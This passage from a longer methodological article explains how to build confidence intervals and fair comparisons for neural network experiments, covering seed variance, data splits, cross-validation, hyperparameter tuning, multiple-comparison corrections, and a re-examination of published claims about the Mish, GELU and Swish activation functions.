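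Training the same recipe many times and keeping the best scorer is therefore close to useless for choosing a network to deploy. Comparisons still need the run counts from the previous section, because chance variation in test-set scores can hide a small gap whether or not that variation reflects differences in quality. But a detected gap means something different. Suppose that A's mean accuracy is 0.15 points higher than B's, both on the test set and on new images. With a test-set standard deviation of σ = 0.149, a run of A outscores a run of B on the test set 76% of the time. With a true standard deviation of 0.033, A's run is the better network more than 99.9% of the time. Judging by how often A outscores B on the test set, as Bouthillier's criterion does, can therefore make a consistent improvement look unreliable.

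None of this is safe to assume outside standard, fully trained image classifiers:

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

MRPC is a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. After four epochs, nearly all of the variation between runs reflects real differences in quality between networks. The two BERT models both look unstable, but only the larger one produces networks of very different quality, so it is worth training that model several times and keeping the best network. Too high a learning rate also causes real differences. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148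 to 0.168 points, but made the estimated true variance five times as large.

Jordan calls shifted test data the more important exception. On three test sets whose images differ in kind from the training images, the true variance among the 1,000 ImageNet networks was at least six times as large as on ordinary validation images. A claim about robustness to unfamiliar images therefore needs its own estimate of σ, and a seed that scores well on such a test set may have produced a network that is better on images of that kind in general.

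Retraining also matters for image generators. *The FID Lottery* trained one generator with 25 seeds and drew ten sets of images from each resulting network. FID scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 across networks, compared with 0.14 across sets from the same network. Drawing ten times as many sets would average out more of the variation between sets, but it would not reduce the variation between networks.

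### Intervals over images from one trained network

Some papers make the opposite mistake by training each network once and presenting an interval calculated from the test images as evidence about the architectures. Such an interval is valid for the two trained networks, but it doesn't measure how the results would vary with retraining.

In the simulations by Knopov and Shvai, where retraining changed a network's real quality a lot, intervals of this kind contained the true gap only about 53% of the time. Averaging several runs did not raise this rate if the interval ignored the variation between them, because the interval narrowed as fast as the estimate improved.

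The 53% is not a general failure rate. With Jordan's 64-epoch networks, an interval over images from one run of each arm would be nearly right for new images, because the runs differ almost entirely by chance in which individual images they classify correctly, and the variation across test images already reflects that chance. But one run per arm is not enough to tell whether this is the case. From only three repeated runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates the variation from retraining at roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from its 1,000 test items.

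Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties*, recommend the binomial formula to authors and reviewers as an approximation that takes little computation. They checked it with three architectures on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They divided the images into 20 parts of 670, held out each part in turn, and repeated this with six seeds. For a single seed, the formula matched the spread of scores across the 20 parts. When they included all six seeds, it consistently underestimated the spread, which they attribute to the extra randomness of training.

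Steinbach and colleagues also added 95% binomial intervals to a chart from *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, a prominent 2022 conference paper that had reported that attention layers at the end of a ResNet significantly improve its accuracy. The interval of every version with attention overlapped that of the plain ResNet. This is a reason for caution about the word "significantly", but it doesn't show that the improvement was chance. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, and every version was tested on the same images, so much of the binomial error cancels when they are compared. An image-by-image comparison would have been more informative, and Steinbach and colleagues describe their intervals as only a first step towards such a comparison.

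Adding the binomial variance to the run-to-run variance is also wrong when all runs share one test set. Knopov and Shvai found that the binomial variance was 3.6 times as large as the variance between runs on SST-2, the film-review task, because all 25 runs classified the same 82% of reviews correctly. For a claim about that test set, adding the two would have raised the required number of runs per arm from 5 to 20.

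The standard way of testing few-shot learning, where a system has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples, has a version of this problem. Researchers generate hundreds of small test tasks, often called episodes, from one dataset and calculate the interval from the scores on them, but the tasks reuse the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the common setting of 600 tasks, each with five classes, five labelled examples per class and 15 test images per class. Every task uses 100 images, so on a texture dataset with 840 test images, each image appears about 71 times on average. Adding more tasks would eventually shrink the interval to almost nothing, even with no new images.

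Lafargue and colleagues compared this with tasks that never share an image. The results below are for a simple classifier (logistic regression) on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images.

| Dataset | Test images | Interval with reused images | Interval without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
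| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7.7 million | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On the texture dataset, the interval for new images is almost nine times as wide as the usual one. A rival pretrained network, DINO, beats CLIP there by 3.7 points, well outside the margins of the usual intervals, but the two can't be separated when tasks don't reuse images. On Quickdraw, the interval without reuse is narrower than the usual one, because millions of drawings allow far more than 600 separate tasks. Testing both methods on the same tasks recovers some precision, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. On the traffic-sign dataset, two methods' task scores had a correlation of 0.675, and for one pair of methods the paired test reversed the conclusion from the usual intervals.

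None of these intervals says anything about retraining the underlying networks, which the comparison treats as fixed.

### Data splits

Many datasets have no official test set, so researchers split the data at random, and the split affects the score. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* is unusually explicit that its intervals describe variation among four runs, not uncertainty over new photographs or new data splits.

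Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each choice contributes to the variation in results. They used five cases: an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a network that outlines objects in photographs, BERT on two language tasks, and a small network that predicts how fragments of protein bind. For each source of variation, they ran training 200 times, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew training examples at random with replacement and tested on the examples not drawn.

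The choice of data caused the most variation in every case. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the order of the data had about the same effect as the weights. The size of the test set explains most of the effect of the data, because the binomial formula predicted the spread well. The formula gives a spread of 0.29 points for the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 10,000 test images, and 2.8 points for RTE, with 277 examples.

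A seed sometimes changes the data split too, even when no one intended to measure the effect of the split. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used three seeds on a planning benchmark with only five to ten problems per area, and each seed also determined which problems were held out. Two seeds happened to hold out the same problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points, while changing the held-out problems changed the score by 11.0 points. The paper warns that its three-seed spread understates the true variation because it covers only two different splits.

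**The formula for runs that share a choice.** If k runs share one data split, their scores are correlated as estimates of what the recipe would achieve on average over splits. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of their mean as

σ²/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single run's score when everything varies, and ρ is the correlation between runs that share the choice. The first term shrinks with more runs. The second approaches ρσ², so even unlimited runs are worth no more than 1/ρ fully independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is two.

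A shared choice moves all the scores together, so it does not add to their spread and cannot be detected from them. With ρ = 0.5 and five runs, the standard error calculated from the scores would typically be about 0.32σ, while the true standard error is 0.77σ.

To see how much this matters in practice, Bouthillier and colleagues compared several ways of spending 100 runs with an ideal procedure that repeats everything, including the search for good hyperparameters:

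| What varied over 100 runs | Equivalent number of ideal repeats |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
| Data splits only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except hyperparameters | 2 to 100 |

The ideal procedure took 1,070 hours for 100 repeats, while each of the faster ones took 21. Varying everything except the hyperparameters is therefore a good compromise, and Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it.

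The common practice of changing only the seed for the starting weights does poorly in the first row, but the weights probably have little to do with it. Any small disturbance early in training produces nearly the full run-to-run spread, so varying the weights already averages out most of the effect of data order and augmentation. It can't average out the effects of the split and the hyperparameters, which stayed fixed. The row therefore matters most to researchers who have small datasets and make their own splits. For a claim about CIFAR-10's official test set, changing the split would add noise to the estimate and make the result impossible to compare with published ones.

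### Cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the data several times, trains on one part and tests on the other each time, and averages the scores. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows more precisely why this can reduce error that repeated seeds can't. The paper divides the error from a limited test set into two parts. The first comes from which examples are in the test set, and every run on that split shares it. The second comes from which of those examples a particular run gets wrong. Retraining on the same split averages out the second part, but only new splits reduce the first.

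They measure the benefit by how much larger a single test set would have to be to give equally precise results. In simulations with 200 splits, it would have to be about 5 times as large for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 10 times as large for a small neural network. On real data, which included tissue scans and restaurant reviews, 20 splits were as precise as a single test set up to about 11 times as large. In all of their experiments, precision was still improving at the point where the common advice is to stop, which is when every example has been held out once (five splits, if each holds out a fifth of the data).

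The gain depends on how often networks from different splits make the same mistakes. Eve and colleagues multiply the correlation between two networks' errors on shared test examples by the fraction of data held out, and call the result the redundancy, ω. The gain from K splits is then roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

With 20 splits and a fifth of the data held out, a correlation of 0.25 gives ω = 0.05 and a gain of about 10, while a correlation of 0.9 gives a gain of only 4.5. Three splits are enough to estimate ω roughly, so a researcher can decide early whether to continue.

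Cross-validation can also change which network ranks higher. When Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on 3,000 reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70 to 85% of single-split comparisons, but it occasionally failed badly, so BERT had a slightly higher mean. BERT ranked higher in 24% of the repeated experiments when they used a single split, and in 56% when they used the average over 20 splits. Both rankings are valid, since they describe the usual outcome and the average respectively, but a handful of runs without a failure can't show the difference.

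Adding splits does not make a significance test proportionally more powerful, because the splits share examples and the interval needs a correction like the one Yadav used. Eve and colleagues found that the averages ranked the two methods correctly far more often than tests within one cross-validation detected a real difference. For small datasets, repeated splitting is still the best use of extra training. On ImageNet, it would multiply an already large amount of computation to reduce an error that mostly cancels when the two methods are compared.

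### Settings tuned for one of the arms

An interval can be correct in every respect discussed so far and still describe an unfair comparison. Suppose a laboratory has spent years tuning the learning rate, weight decay and augmentation for a network with ReLU. If it replaces ReLU with another activation function and changes nothing else, the new function is at a disadvantage because the settings were chosen for ReLU. Fifty runs with each function would give a precise estimate of the difference between them, but that difference would still include the effect of the disadvantage.

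Comparing activation functions under the same training settings is fair if the question is whether a new function can replace ReLU in an existing recipe. Finding out which function is better requires tuning the settings for each. Knopov and Shvai found GELU and tanh equivalent within 1 point, but they trained both with a learning rate of 0.001 and the same other settings, so they tested only whether one could replace the other in that recipe.

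In 2021, Wightman and colleagues found that ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, when both were trained with a recipe developed for ResNet-50, but lost when both were trained with a recipe developed for DeiT-S. A paper that used only one of these recipes could have reported a clear winner. Retuning the weaker network does not always change the result, though. In the same year, Narang and colleagues, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of changes to the transformer with the baseline's settings. They then searched for better settings for the Universal Transformer, which had done badly, but it still did not catch up with the unmodified transformer.

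Researchers in several areas have had to revise their conclusions after more careful tuning or evaluation. Bouthillier and colleagues give as examples recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning, which trains networks to judge similarity. *The FID Lottery* cites an earlier finding that most of the reported improvements in generative adversarial networks, once the leading image generators, disappeared when every version had the same tuning budget.

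Reveron-Fonseca's 2026 experiments show that an unequal comparison can mislead badly even when the statistics are good. In the first experiment, the agent with memory led by 25.1 points, but it also had four times as many weights and could keep track of time, which mattered because episodes ended after 32 steps. In the second experiment, it led the original small agent by 34 points. Making the memory-free agent wider accounted for 9% of that lead, and telling it the time accounted for 78%. Against an agent with both changes, the agent with memory led by 3.3 points. The interval from the first experiment precisely measured a real gap between two programs, but most of that gap did not come from remembering what the agent had seen.

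For two of the new memory-free agents, Reveron-Fonseca also tried three learning rates, using three seeds not used in the final results. The original rate was best for the wide agent that was given the time. For an agent that was given its last four observations, a lower rate raised the average score during training from 0.31 to 0.42, so the default would have made it look much worse. The agent with memory kept its original rate without a search. The remaining 3.3-point lead is therefore between a tuned network and an untuned one, and tuning both might have widened it.

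Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds can change rank after tuning. *The FID Lottery* tuned guidance, a setting that controls how strongly an image generator follows the requested class, separately for each of its 25 networks and each set of images. This reduced the relative spread of the scores from 1.26% to 0.67%, but eight of the networks moved at least five places in the ranking. A ranking at one shared setting may therefore not hold when each network gets its own. Because these networks differed only by seed, the result doesn't show that one architecture would overtake another.

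The simplest way to keep tuning from biasing a comparison is to give each method the same number of tuning trials over a range that suits it, choose the settings on validation images rather than test images, and then retrain with new seeds. New seeds matter because the winning setting usually owes part of its score to luck. With unequal budgets, this luck favours the method with more trials. Suppose all settings are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points. If one method gets ten trials and the other three, and the paper reports the best run of each, the first will appear better by about 0.10 points on average.

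Searching the same range of settings for both arms can be unfair. If ReLU's best learning rate is in the middle of the range and the other activation function's is beyond the end, the comparison favours ReLU even when both get the same number of trials. Finding the best setting at the edge of the range suggests that the range should be extended.

When each arm is tuned once and only the final training is repeated, the interval still leaves out variation from the hyperparameter search, since another search might have chosen different values. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with each of three common methods, using up to 200 trials per search. On average, the final scores varied about as much as they did with different starting weights. That comparison probably exaggerates the role of tuning, because any change of settings also causes ordinary run-to-run variation. Their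 experiment with 100 runs is better evidence. In the worst case, 100 runs with fixed hyperparameters were only as informative as two ideal repeats, and in the best case fixing the hyperparameters caused no noticeable loss.

Eve and colleagues take the consistent view that the search is part of the method, provided that it uses only training data, so the result should include chance variation from the search. A complete interval would then require a new search for every run. With 200 trials per search, five runs for each of the two networks would take about 2,000 training runs, which is impractical for almost anyone training a modern image classifier. A comparison with one search per network is still useful, but its interval applies only to the two tuned recipes, not to every way of tuning the networks.

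## Ranking many activation functions at once

Papers that introduce an activation function usually compare it with many others, which causes problems that don't arise with only two arms. Mish is a good example because its author published means and standard deviations from many runs. Misra (2019), in *Mish*, trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with twelve activation functions, 23 times each, and changed only the function. With 23 runs, the 95% confidence interval is the mean ± 0.43 standard deviations. The table shows seven of the twelve functions:

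| Function | Mean accuracy (%) | Mish's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mish | 87.48 ± 0.17 | | |
| GELU | 87.37 ± 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.15 to 0.37 |
| Swish | 87.32 ± 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.40 |
| RReLU | 86.87 ± 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| Leaky ReLU | 86.85 ± 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.89 |
| ReLU | 86.66 ± 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.12 |
| ELU | 86.41 ± 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.86 to 1.29 |

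(Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero, RReLU picks that slope at random during training, and ELU uses an exponential curve.)

Mish is clearly better than ReLU on this network, but the experiment can't distinguish it from GELU or Swish. Detecting a true gap of 0.11 points would take about 250 runs per arm by the run-count formula, and detecting a gap of 0.16 points would take about 105.

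Two of the remaining five rows in the paper appear to be copying errors. Misra lists ISRU at 86.85% with a standard deviation of 0.11, the lowest of the twelve. These figures match an earlier three-run result for a different function, Flatten T-Swish, on the project's GitHub page, *Mish*. The same page gives ISRU's interval over 23 runs as 83.45 ± 0.43. The paper's tanh row matches the result for a rescaled tanh, while ordinary tanh scored 83.15 ± 0.30.

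The GitHub page also covers 34 functions, compared with twelve in the paper. One that the paper omits is E-Swish, which multiplies Swish by a constant, here 1.75. Its mean was 87.49%, higher than that of Mish, which had the highest mean of the twelve published functions.

### What happened after the first three runs

Misra originally trained each function three times. The settings match those of the larger experiment: 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. On a forum run by fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, participants in the 2019 thread *Meet Mish* discussed whether three runs were enough. Misra then added 20 runs per function, apparently keeping the first three. If so, simple subtraction gives the mean of the new runs:

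| Function | First 3 runs (%) | All 23 runs (%) | The 20 new runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mish | 87.93 | 87.48 | 87.41 |
| ELisH | 87.86 | 87.38 | 87.30 |
| E-Swish | 87.54 | 87.49 | 87.49 |
| Swish | 87.36 | 87.32 | 87.32 |
| GELU | 87.28 | 87.37 | 87.38 |
| ReLU | 87.06 | 86.66 | 86.60 |

After three runs, Mish led Swish by 0.57 points, with a p-value of 0.002 and an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. In the new runs, Mish led Swish by only 0.09 points and GELU by 0.03. Most of Mish's 0.11-point lead over GELU in the published table therefore comes from the first three runs.

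The early result looked convincing partly because Mish's three scores happened to be very close together, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.40 over all 23 runs. A three-run standard deviation that far below the true value occurs about 1% of the time for a single function, but the chance that it occurs for at least one of 34 functions is about one in three.

One forum participant calculated that, if the means and standard deviations stayed the same, Mish's lead over Swish would need more than 50 runs per function to be significant. That is correct, but if the true gap were 0.16 points, 50 runs per function would detect it only about half the time. Another participant in *Meet Mish* warned that adding runs after a failed significance test undermines the test. Here the extra runs weakened the claim, and Misra published the weaker result. A later version of the project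 page, copied by Ecosyste.ms' *mish*, no longer includes the three-run table.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Like the best of several runs, the highest of several means usually owes part of its lead to luck. If twelve functions are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best observed mean exceeds the true mean by an average of 1.63σ/√n. With σ = 0.4 points, roughly Mish's standard deviation, the effects are:

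| Runs per function | Winner's lead over the true mean (points) | Winner's lead over second place | Winner's lead over last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 23 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

With one run each, twelve identical functions would therefore typically produce a ranking that spans more than a point.

Real activation functions are not all equally good, and those far behind have no chance of ranking first. Of the twelve published functions, only Mish, GELU and Swish are close enough to compete for first place. If those three were equally good, chance alone would put the leader about 0.08 points above their common mean after 23 runs, and Mish is 0.09 points above it.

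Misra had chosen to propose Mish before comparing the twelve functions, so it wasn't picked for winning that comparison. But Misra made the earlier choice by comparing Mish with several similar formulas on CIFAR-10, using three runs each, and this kind of selection also favours lucky scores.

The remedy is to retrain the leading functions with new seeds and report only the new runs. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) did something similar in *Searching for Activation Functions*, which introduced Swish. A program generated candidate formulas and ranked them by the accuracy of a small ResNet-20 trained briefly with each. They then retested the best new formulas on three larger networks, five times each. Six of the eight matched or beat ReLU on ResNet-164, but one of the other two scored 85.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with ReLU's 93.8%. A gap that large is probably due more to the change of network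 than to luck in the original ranking, but retesting would reveal either problem.

### Sixty-six comparisons

Twelve functions make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of 3.3 pairs would appear to differ. The chance of at least one false difference would be about 72%. (It is lower than for 66 independent tests because every function appears in eleven pairs.)

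The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 66 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.00076, and each interval has a confidence level of 99.924%. The chance of finding at least one false difference is then at most 5%, regardless of how the tests are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never detects fewer differences. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

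Fewer comparisons need less correction. A researcher who decides in advance to compare Mish with each of the other eleven functions runs only eleven tests. In the project's data, nine of the eleven p-values are below 0.0001 and pass Holm's limits. The next smallest, 0.197 for Swish, is above its limit of 0.05/2, so the procedure stops there. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) similarly tests each function only against GELU, using ten seeds for one network and three for another. But a researcher who picks the reference function because it scored highest has in effect compared all the pairs.

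Tukey's method is designed for all pairwise comparisons. It uses the distribution of the difference between the highest and lowest of several equally good means, so it corrects exactly for what happens when a reader looks for the biggest gap. The usual version assumes that all arms have the same standard deviation. The Games–Howell version combines Tukey's idea with Welch's standard error, which suits activation functions because some of them vary much more than others. For Mish's lead over ReLU, the choice of method makes this difference:

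| Method | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Welch, no correction | 0.52 to 1.12 |
| Games–Howell, all 66 pairs | 0.31 to 1.33 |
| Bonferroni, all 66 pairs | 0.28 to 1.36 |

The conclusion about ReLU holds under every correction, but detecting small gaps requires many more runs after correction. At Bonferroni's threshold for 66 pairs, 80% power requires about 2.3 times as many runs as a single comparison, so comparing Mish with GELU takes about 565 runs per arm instead of 250.

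### Reporting a group that is tied for best

Bolding one winner in a table encourages readers to ignore the intervals. A more accurate summary lists every function that the experiment could not distinguish from the leader. To find these functions, a researcher calculates corrected intervals for the difference between the highest mean and each of the other means, and keeps every function whose interval includes zero.

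In Misra's experiment, the Games–Howell intervals for Mish's lead, in percentage points, are −0.34 to 0.55 over GELU, −0.26 to 0.57 over Swish and 0.18 to 1.04 over RReLU, which ranked fourth. A suitable report would be: "Mish (87.48%), GELU (87.37%) and Swish (87.32%) had the highest means, and we could not distinguish between them with 23 runs each. Mish scored higher than each of the other nine." The table could show the top three in bold.

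Being in the group tied for best does not show that a function is as good as the leader. The full list of 34 functions has 561 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00009. At that threshold, the group contains E-Swish, Mish, ELisH, GELU and Swish, but also PReLU, which learns its slope for negative inputs. PReLU's mean was 85.66%, 1.8 points below the leader, but its standard deviation was so large, at 2.24 points, that the gap was not significant after the correction. Printing each function's mean and interval next to the group prevents readers from mistaking this uncertainty for a good result.

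A function can also tie with two others that are distinguishable from each other, so ties don't divide a whole ranking into separate tiers. With the same correction for 66 pairs, ReLU is not distinguishable from RReLU above it or from ELU below it, but RReLU is distinguishable from ELU. Defining one group relative to the leader is therefore clearer than sorting all the functions into first, second and third class.

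### Winning in every architecture

Misra's other main argument for Mish is its consistency across architectures. A second table compares Mish, Swish and ReLU on CIFAR-10 in eleven architectures, including ResNet-20, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. The table has no error bars, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs. Mish beats Swish in all eleven, by 0.02 to 1.36 points, with a median of 0.27. If these were single runs with the same 0.4-point standard deviation as SqueezeNet, most of the gaps would be too small to be convincing on their own.

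Taken together they are more persuasive. A sign test ignores the size of the gaps and counts only which function is ahead. If each were equally likely to win any row, the probability of one of them winning all eleven would be

2 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.001.

This makes chance an unlikely explanation, provided that the rows are independent and that nobody chose them because of their results.

Each row comes from different training runs, so the training noise is independent across rows. But the rows share a dataset, test images and one researcher's choice of training settings. If those settings happen to suit Mish, they can favour it in every row. The test would then correctly detect an advantage under these settings, but that advantage might disappear under others.

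The eleven rows may also not be representative. In the project page's count of all its vision tests, Mish beat Swish in 53 and lost in 22. Mish would win all eleven tests in only about 1.6% of random draws of eleven from those 75. This doesn't prove selection, because the table may have come from separate experiments. In the same paper's ImageNet comparisons, Mish is ahead of Swish in three, level in one and behind in one.

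Mish's lead in all eleven architectures would be surprising even if Mish were better. If its true lead were 0.27 points in every architecture, with one run per entry and σ = 0.4, Mish would come out ahead in any given architecture 68% of the time, but in all eleven only 1.5% of the time. With σ = 0.2, it would lead in all eleven 13% of the time. The entries may therefore be averages over several runs, less noisy than SqueezeNet's, or a favourable selection. Standard deviations and run counts would help determine which.

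One ImageNet result shows why a single run per architecture is risky. In CSP-ResNeXt-50, Swish scored 64.5%, while Leaky ReLU scored 77.9% and Mish 78.9%. Misra concludes that Swish can't be used in every architecture. Without repeated runs, however, we can't tell whether Swish always fails in this network or failed once by chance.

### How the Swish and GELU papers summarised their runs

Ramachandran and colleagues also used a sign test to compare Swish with seven other functions on nine types of model, eight for images and one for translation. They reported that Swish's improvement over the others was significant. They counted each type of model once, using the median when a type had several results. This is sensible because one network's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are not independent evidence about architectures.

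Their test was one-sided. Leaving out ties, as the sign test normally does, gives these p-values:

| Swish against | Wins, ties, losses | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9, 0, 0 | 0.002 |
| GELU | 8, 1, 0 | 0.004 |
| SELU | 8, 1, 0 | 0.004 |
| PReLU | 6, 3, 0 | 0.016 |
| ELU | 8, 0, 1 | 0.020 |
| Leaky ReLU | 7, 1, 1 | 0.035 |
| Softplus | 6, 2, 1 | 0.063 |

The comparison with Softplus is not significant at the 5% level, so the general claim of significance is slightly too strong. After Holm's correction for seven comparisons, only those with ReLU, GELU and SELU remain significant.

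For CIFAR, the paper gives medians of five runs without any measure of spread. An occasional failed run affects a median less than a mean. On ImageNet, for example, three runs of Inception-ResNet-v2 with ELU scored 75.8, 79.9 and 80.0%, the low score being due to unstable training at the start. The median is 79.9% and the mean is 78.6%. But if scores are normally distributed, the median of five runs is only about as precise as the mean of 3.5 runs.

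The paper reports all three scores for two of its ImageNet networks, so readers can calculate intervals. With Inception-ResNet-v2, ReLU scored 79.5, 79.6 and 79.8%, while Swish scored 80.2, 80.2 and 80.3%. The gap is 0.60 points, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. With Mobile NASNet-A, a network designed for phones, the gap is 1.37 points, with an interval of about 1.0 to 1.7. These scores are better evidence than a count of wins that Swish improves on ReLU in those two networks.

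The paper that introduced GELU, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), gives less information about variation. It reports medians of three or five runs without standard deviations or tests, though Hendrycks and Gimpel tuned the learning rate in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, the median error over three runs was 7.89% for GELU and 8.16% for ReLU. If σ was 0.2 points, the difference between two such medians has a standard error of 0.19 points, so the 0.27-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap on CIFAR-100 was 1.03 points, which is more convincing. GELU had a lower error than ReLU on all four tasks for which the paper gives test errors, but a two-sided sign test on four wins out of four gives a p-value of 0.125.

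### Average ranks

With more than two functions, researchers often rank them in each architecture or dataset and average the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test looks for pairs that differ by more than a critical difference. For K functions and N datasets, *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives this as

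CD = q × √[ K(K + 1) / (6N) ],

where q depends on K and corrects for the number of pairs, much as Tukey's method does.

This makes it easy to report ties. *GraphNetz* (2026) compares four networks for graph-structured data on ten tasks, which gives a critical difference of 1.48 ranks. The best and worst networks differ by 0.80 ranks, so the paper reports all four as one group. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 ways of summarising a language model's internal activity. Of the 171 pairs, 77 differ significantly, and the paper describes the leading methods as a cluster rather than naming a winner.

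Average ranks discard a lot of information. For example, Das, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Gompertz Linear Units*, trained nine architectures on ImageNet with seven activation functions, three seeds each, to test their own function, GoLU. The average ranks calculated from their table are 1.1 for GoLU, 2.6 for GELU, 3.8 for Leaky ReLU, 4.2 for ReLU, 4.4 for Mish, 4.9 for Swish and 7.0 for ELU. The critical difference is 3.0, so GoLU, GELU and Leaky ReLU are tied for best.

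GELU and Mish don't differ significantly by this test either, because their average ranks are only 1.9 apart. Yet GELU scored higher than Mish in all nine architectures. If the researchers had tested only these two functions, GELU would have ranked first and Mish second every time, and the difference of 1.0 in average rank would have exceeded the critical difference for two functions, 0.65. The result for two functions can therefore change with the other functions included, even if their own scores stay the same. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) lists this instability among the limitations of the Nemenyi test.

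Ranks also leave out run-to-run variation. GELU led Mish by 0.04 points in TinyViT and by 1.67 points in DenseNet-121, but each counts as one win. A paper that ranks activation functions across architectures should therefore also report the means and intervals.

### What later comparisons found

Papers that promote another function are useful for judging Mish, GELU and Swish, because their authors have no obvious reason to favour any of the three. Three such papers, published in 2025 and 2026, repeated their runs:

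| Source | Networks and data | Runs | GELU ahead of Mish | Mish ahead of Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | yes, by 0.4 points | no, behind by 0.1 |
| Das and colleagues | 9 architectures, ImageNet | 3 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Arun Prakash A | 4 small architectures, 4 datasets | 5 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

*ULU* (Huo, 2025) introduced a function with separate curves for positive and negative inputs. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (Arun Prakash A, 2026) let a vision transformer learn its own function, then reused that function in other networks. None of the three papers reproduced Misra's ranking of Mish, GELU and Swish. GELU did better than Mish in every comparison, but the evidence on whether Mish does better than Swish is mixed.

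Each architecture appears four times in the 16 results from Arun Prakash A, so the results are not independent. If each architecture counts once, as in the Swish paper, GELU wins four out of four. Agreement between laboratories matters more than a p-value from any one of them. In the Mish project's own tests, for instance, Mish beat GELU 19 times and lost three times, which is the opposite result, with p ≈ 0.0009 on a sign test.

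Comparisons of Swish and GELU have the same problem. In experiments by Ramachandran and colleagues, Swish beat GELU on eight types of model and tied on one, with a two-sided p-value of 0.008. In experiments by Das and colleagues, GELU beat Swish in all nine architectures, with a p-value of 0.004. Both results can be correct under the conditions tested. Ramachandran and colleagues tried three learning rates for each function on ImageNet, whereas Das and colleagues kept each network's standard settings, and the two groups mostly used different architectures.

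New functions also tend to win nearly every comparison in the papers that introduce them. Swish beat ReLU on nine of nine types of model, Mish beat Swish in eleven of eleven architectures, and ULU beat Mish in nine of nine. GoLU came first in eight of nine ImageNet architectures, and Arun Prakash A's learned function came first in 15 of 16 settings. Chance can't explain such records, but the proposers' choices of networks, settings and results to publish could partly explain them.

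Repeated runs do not remove this problem, so the usual corrections still apply. Huo reports that ULU beat GELU by 0.4 points over ten runs, 88.7% to 88.3%. An ordinary interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 0.7 points, but adjusting for comparisons among all nine functions with Tukey's method widens it to about −0.1 to 0.9. Huo had also explored ULU's two parameters on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for the comparison, which may have given ULU a further advantage.

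Some recent comparisons use too few runs to show whether the gaps they report are real. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with three seeds and found 91.97% accuracy for Swish and 91.90% for GELU. Das and colleagues, also with three seeds, found 91.64% and 91.62% for the same network. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) reports that two variants of GELU improved the mean accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. GELU's standard deviation over the five seeds was 0.54 points, so five runs per function would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.1 points or more.

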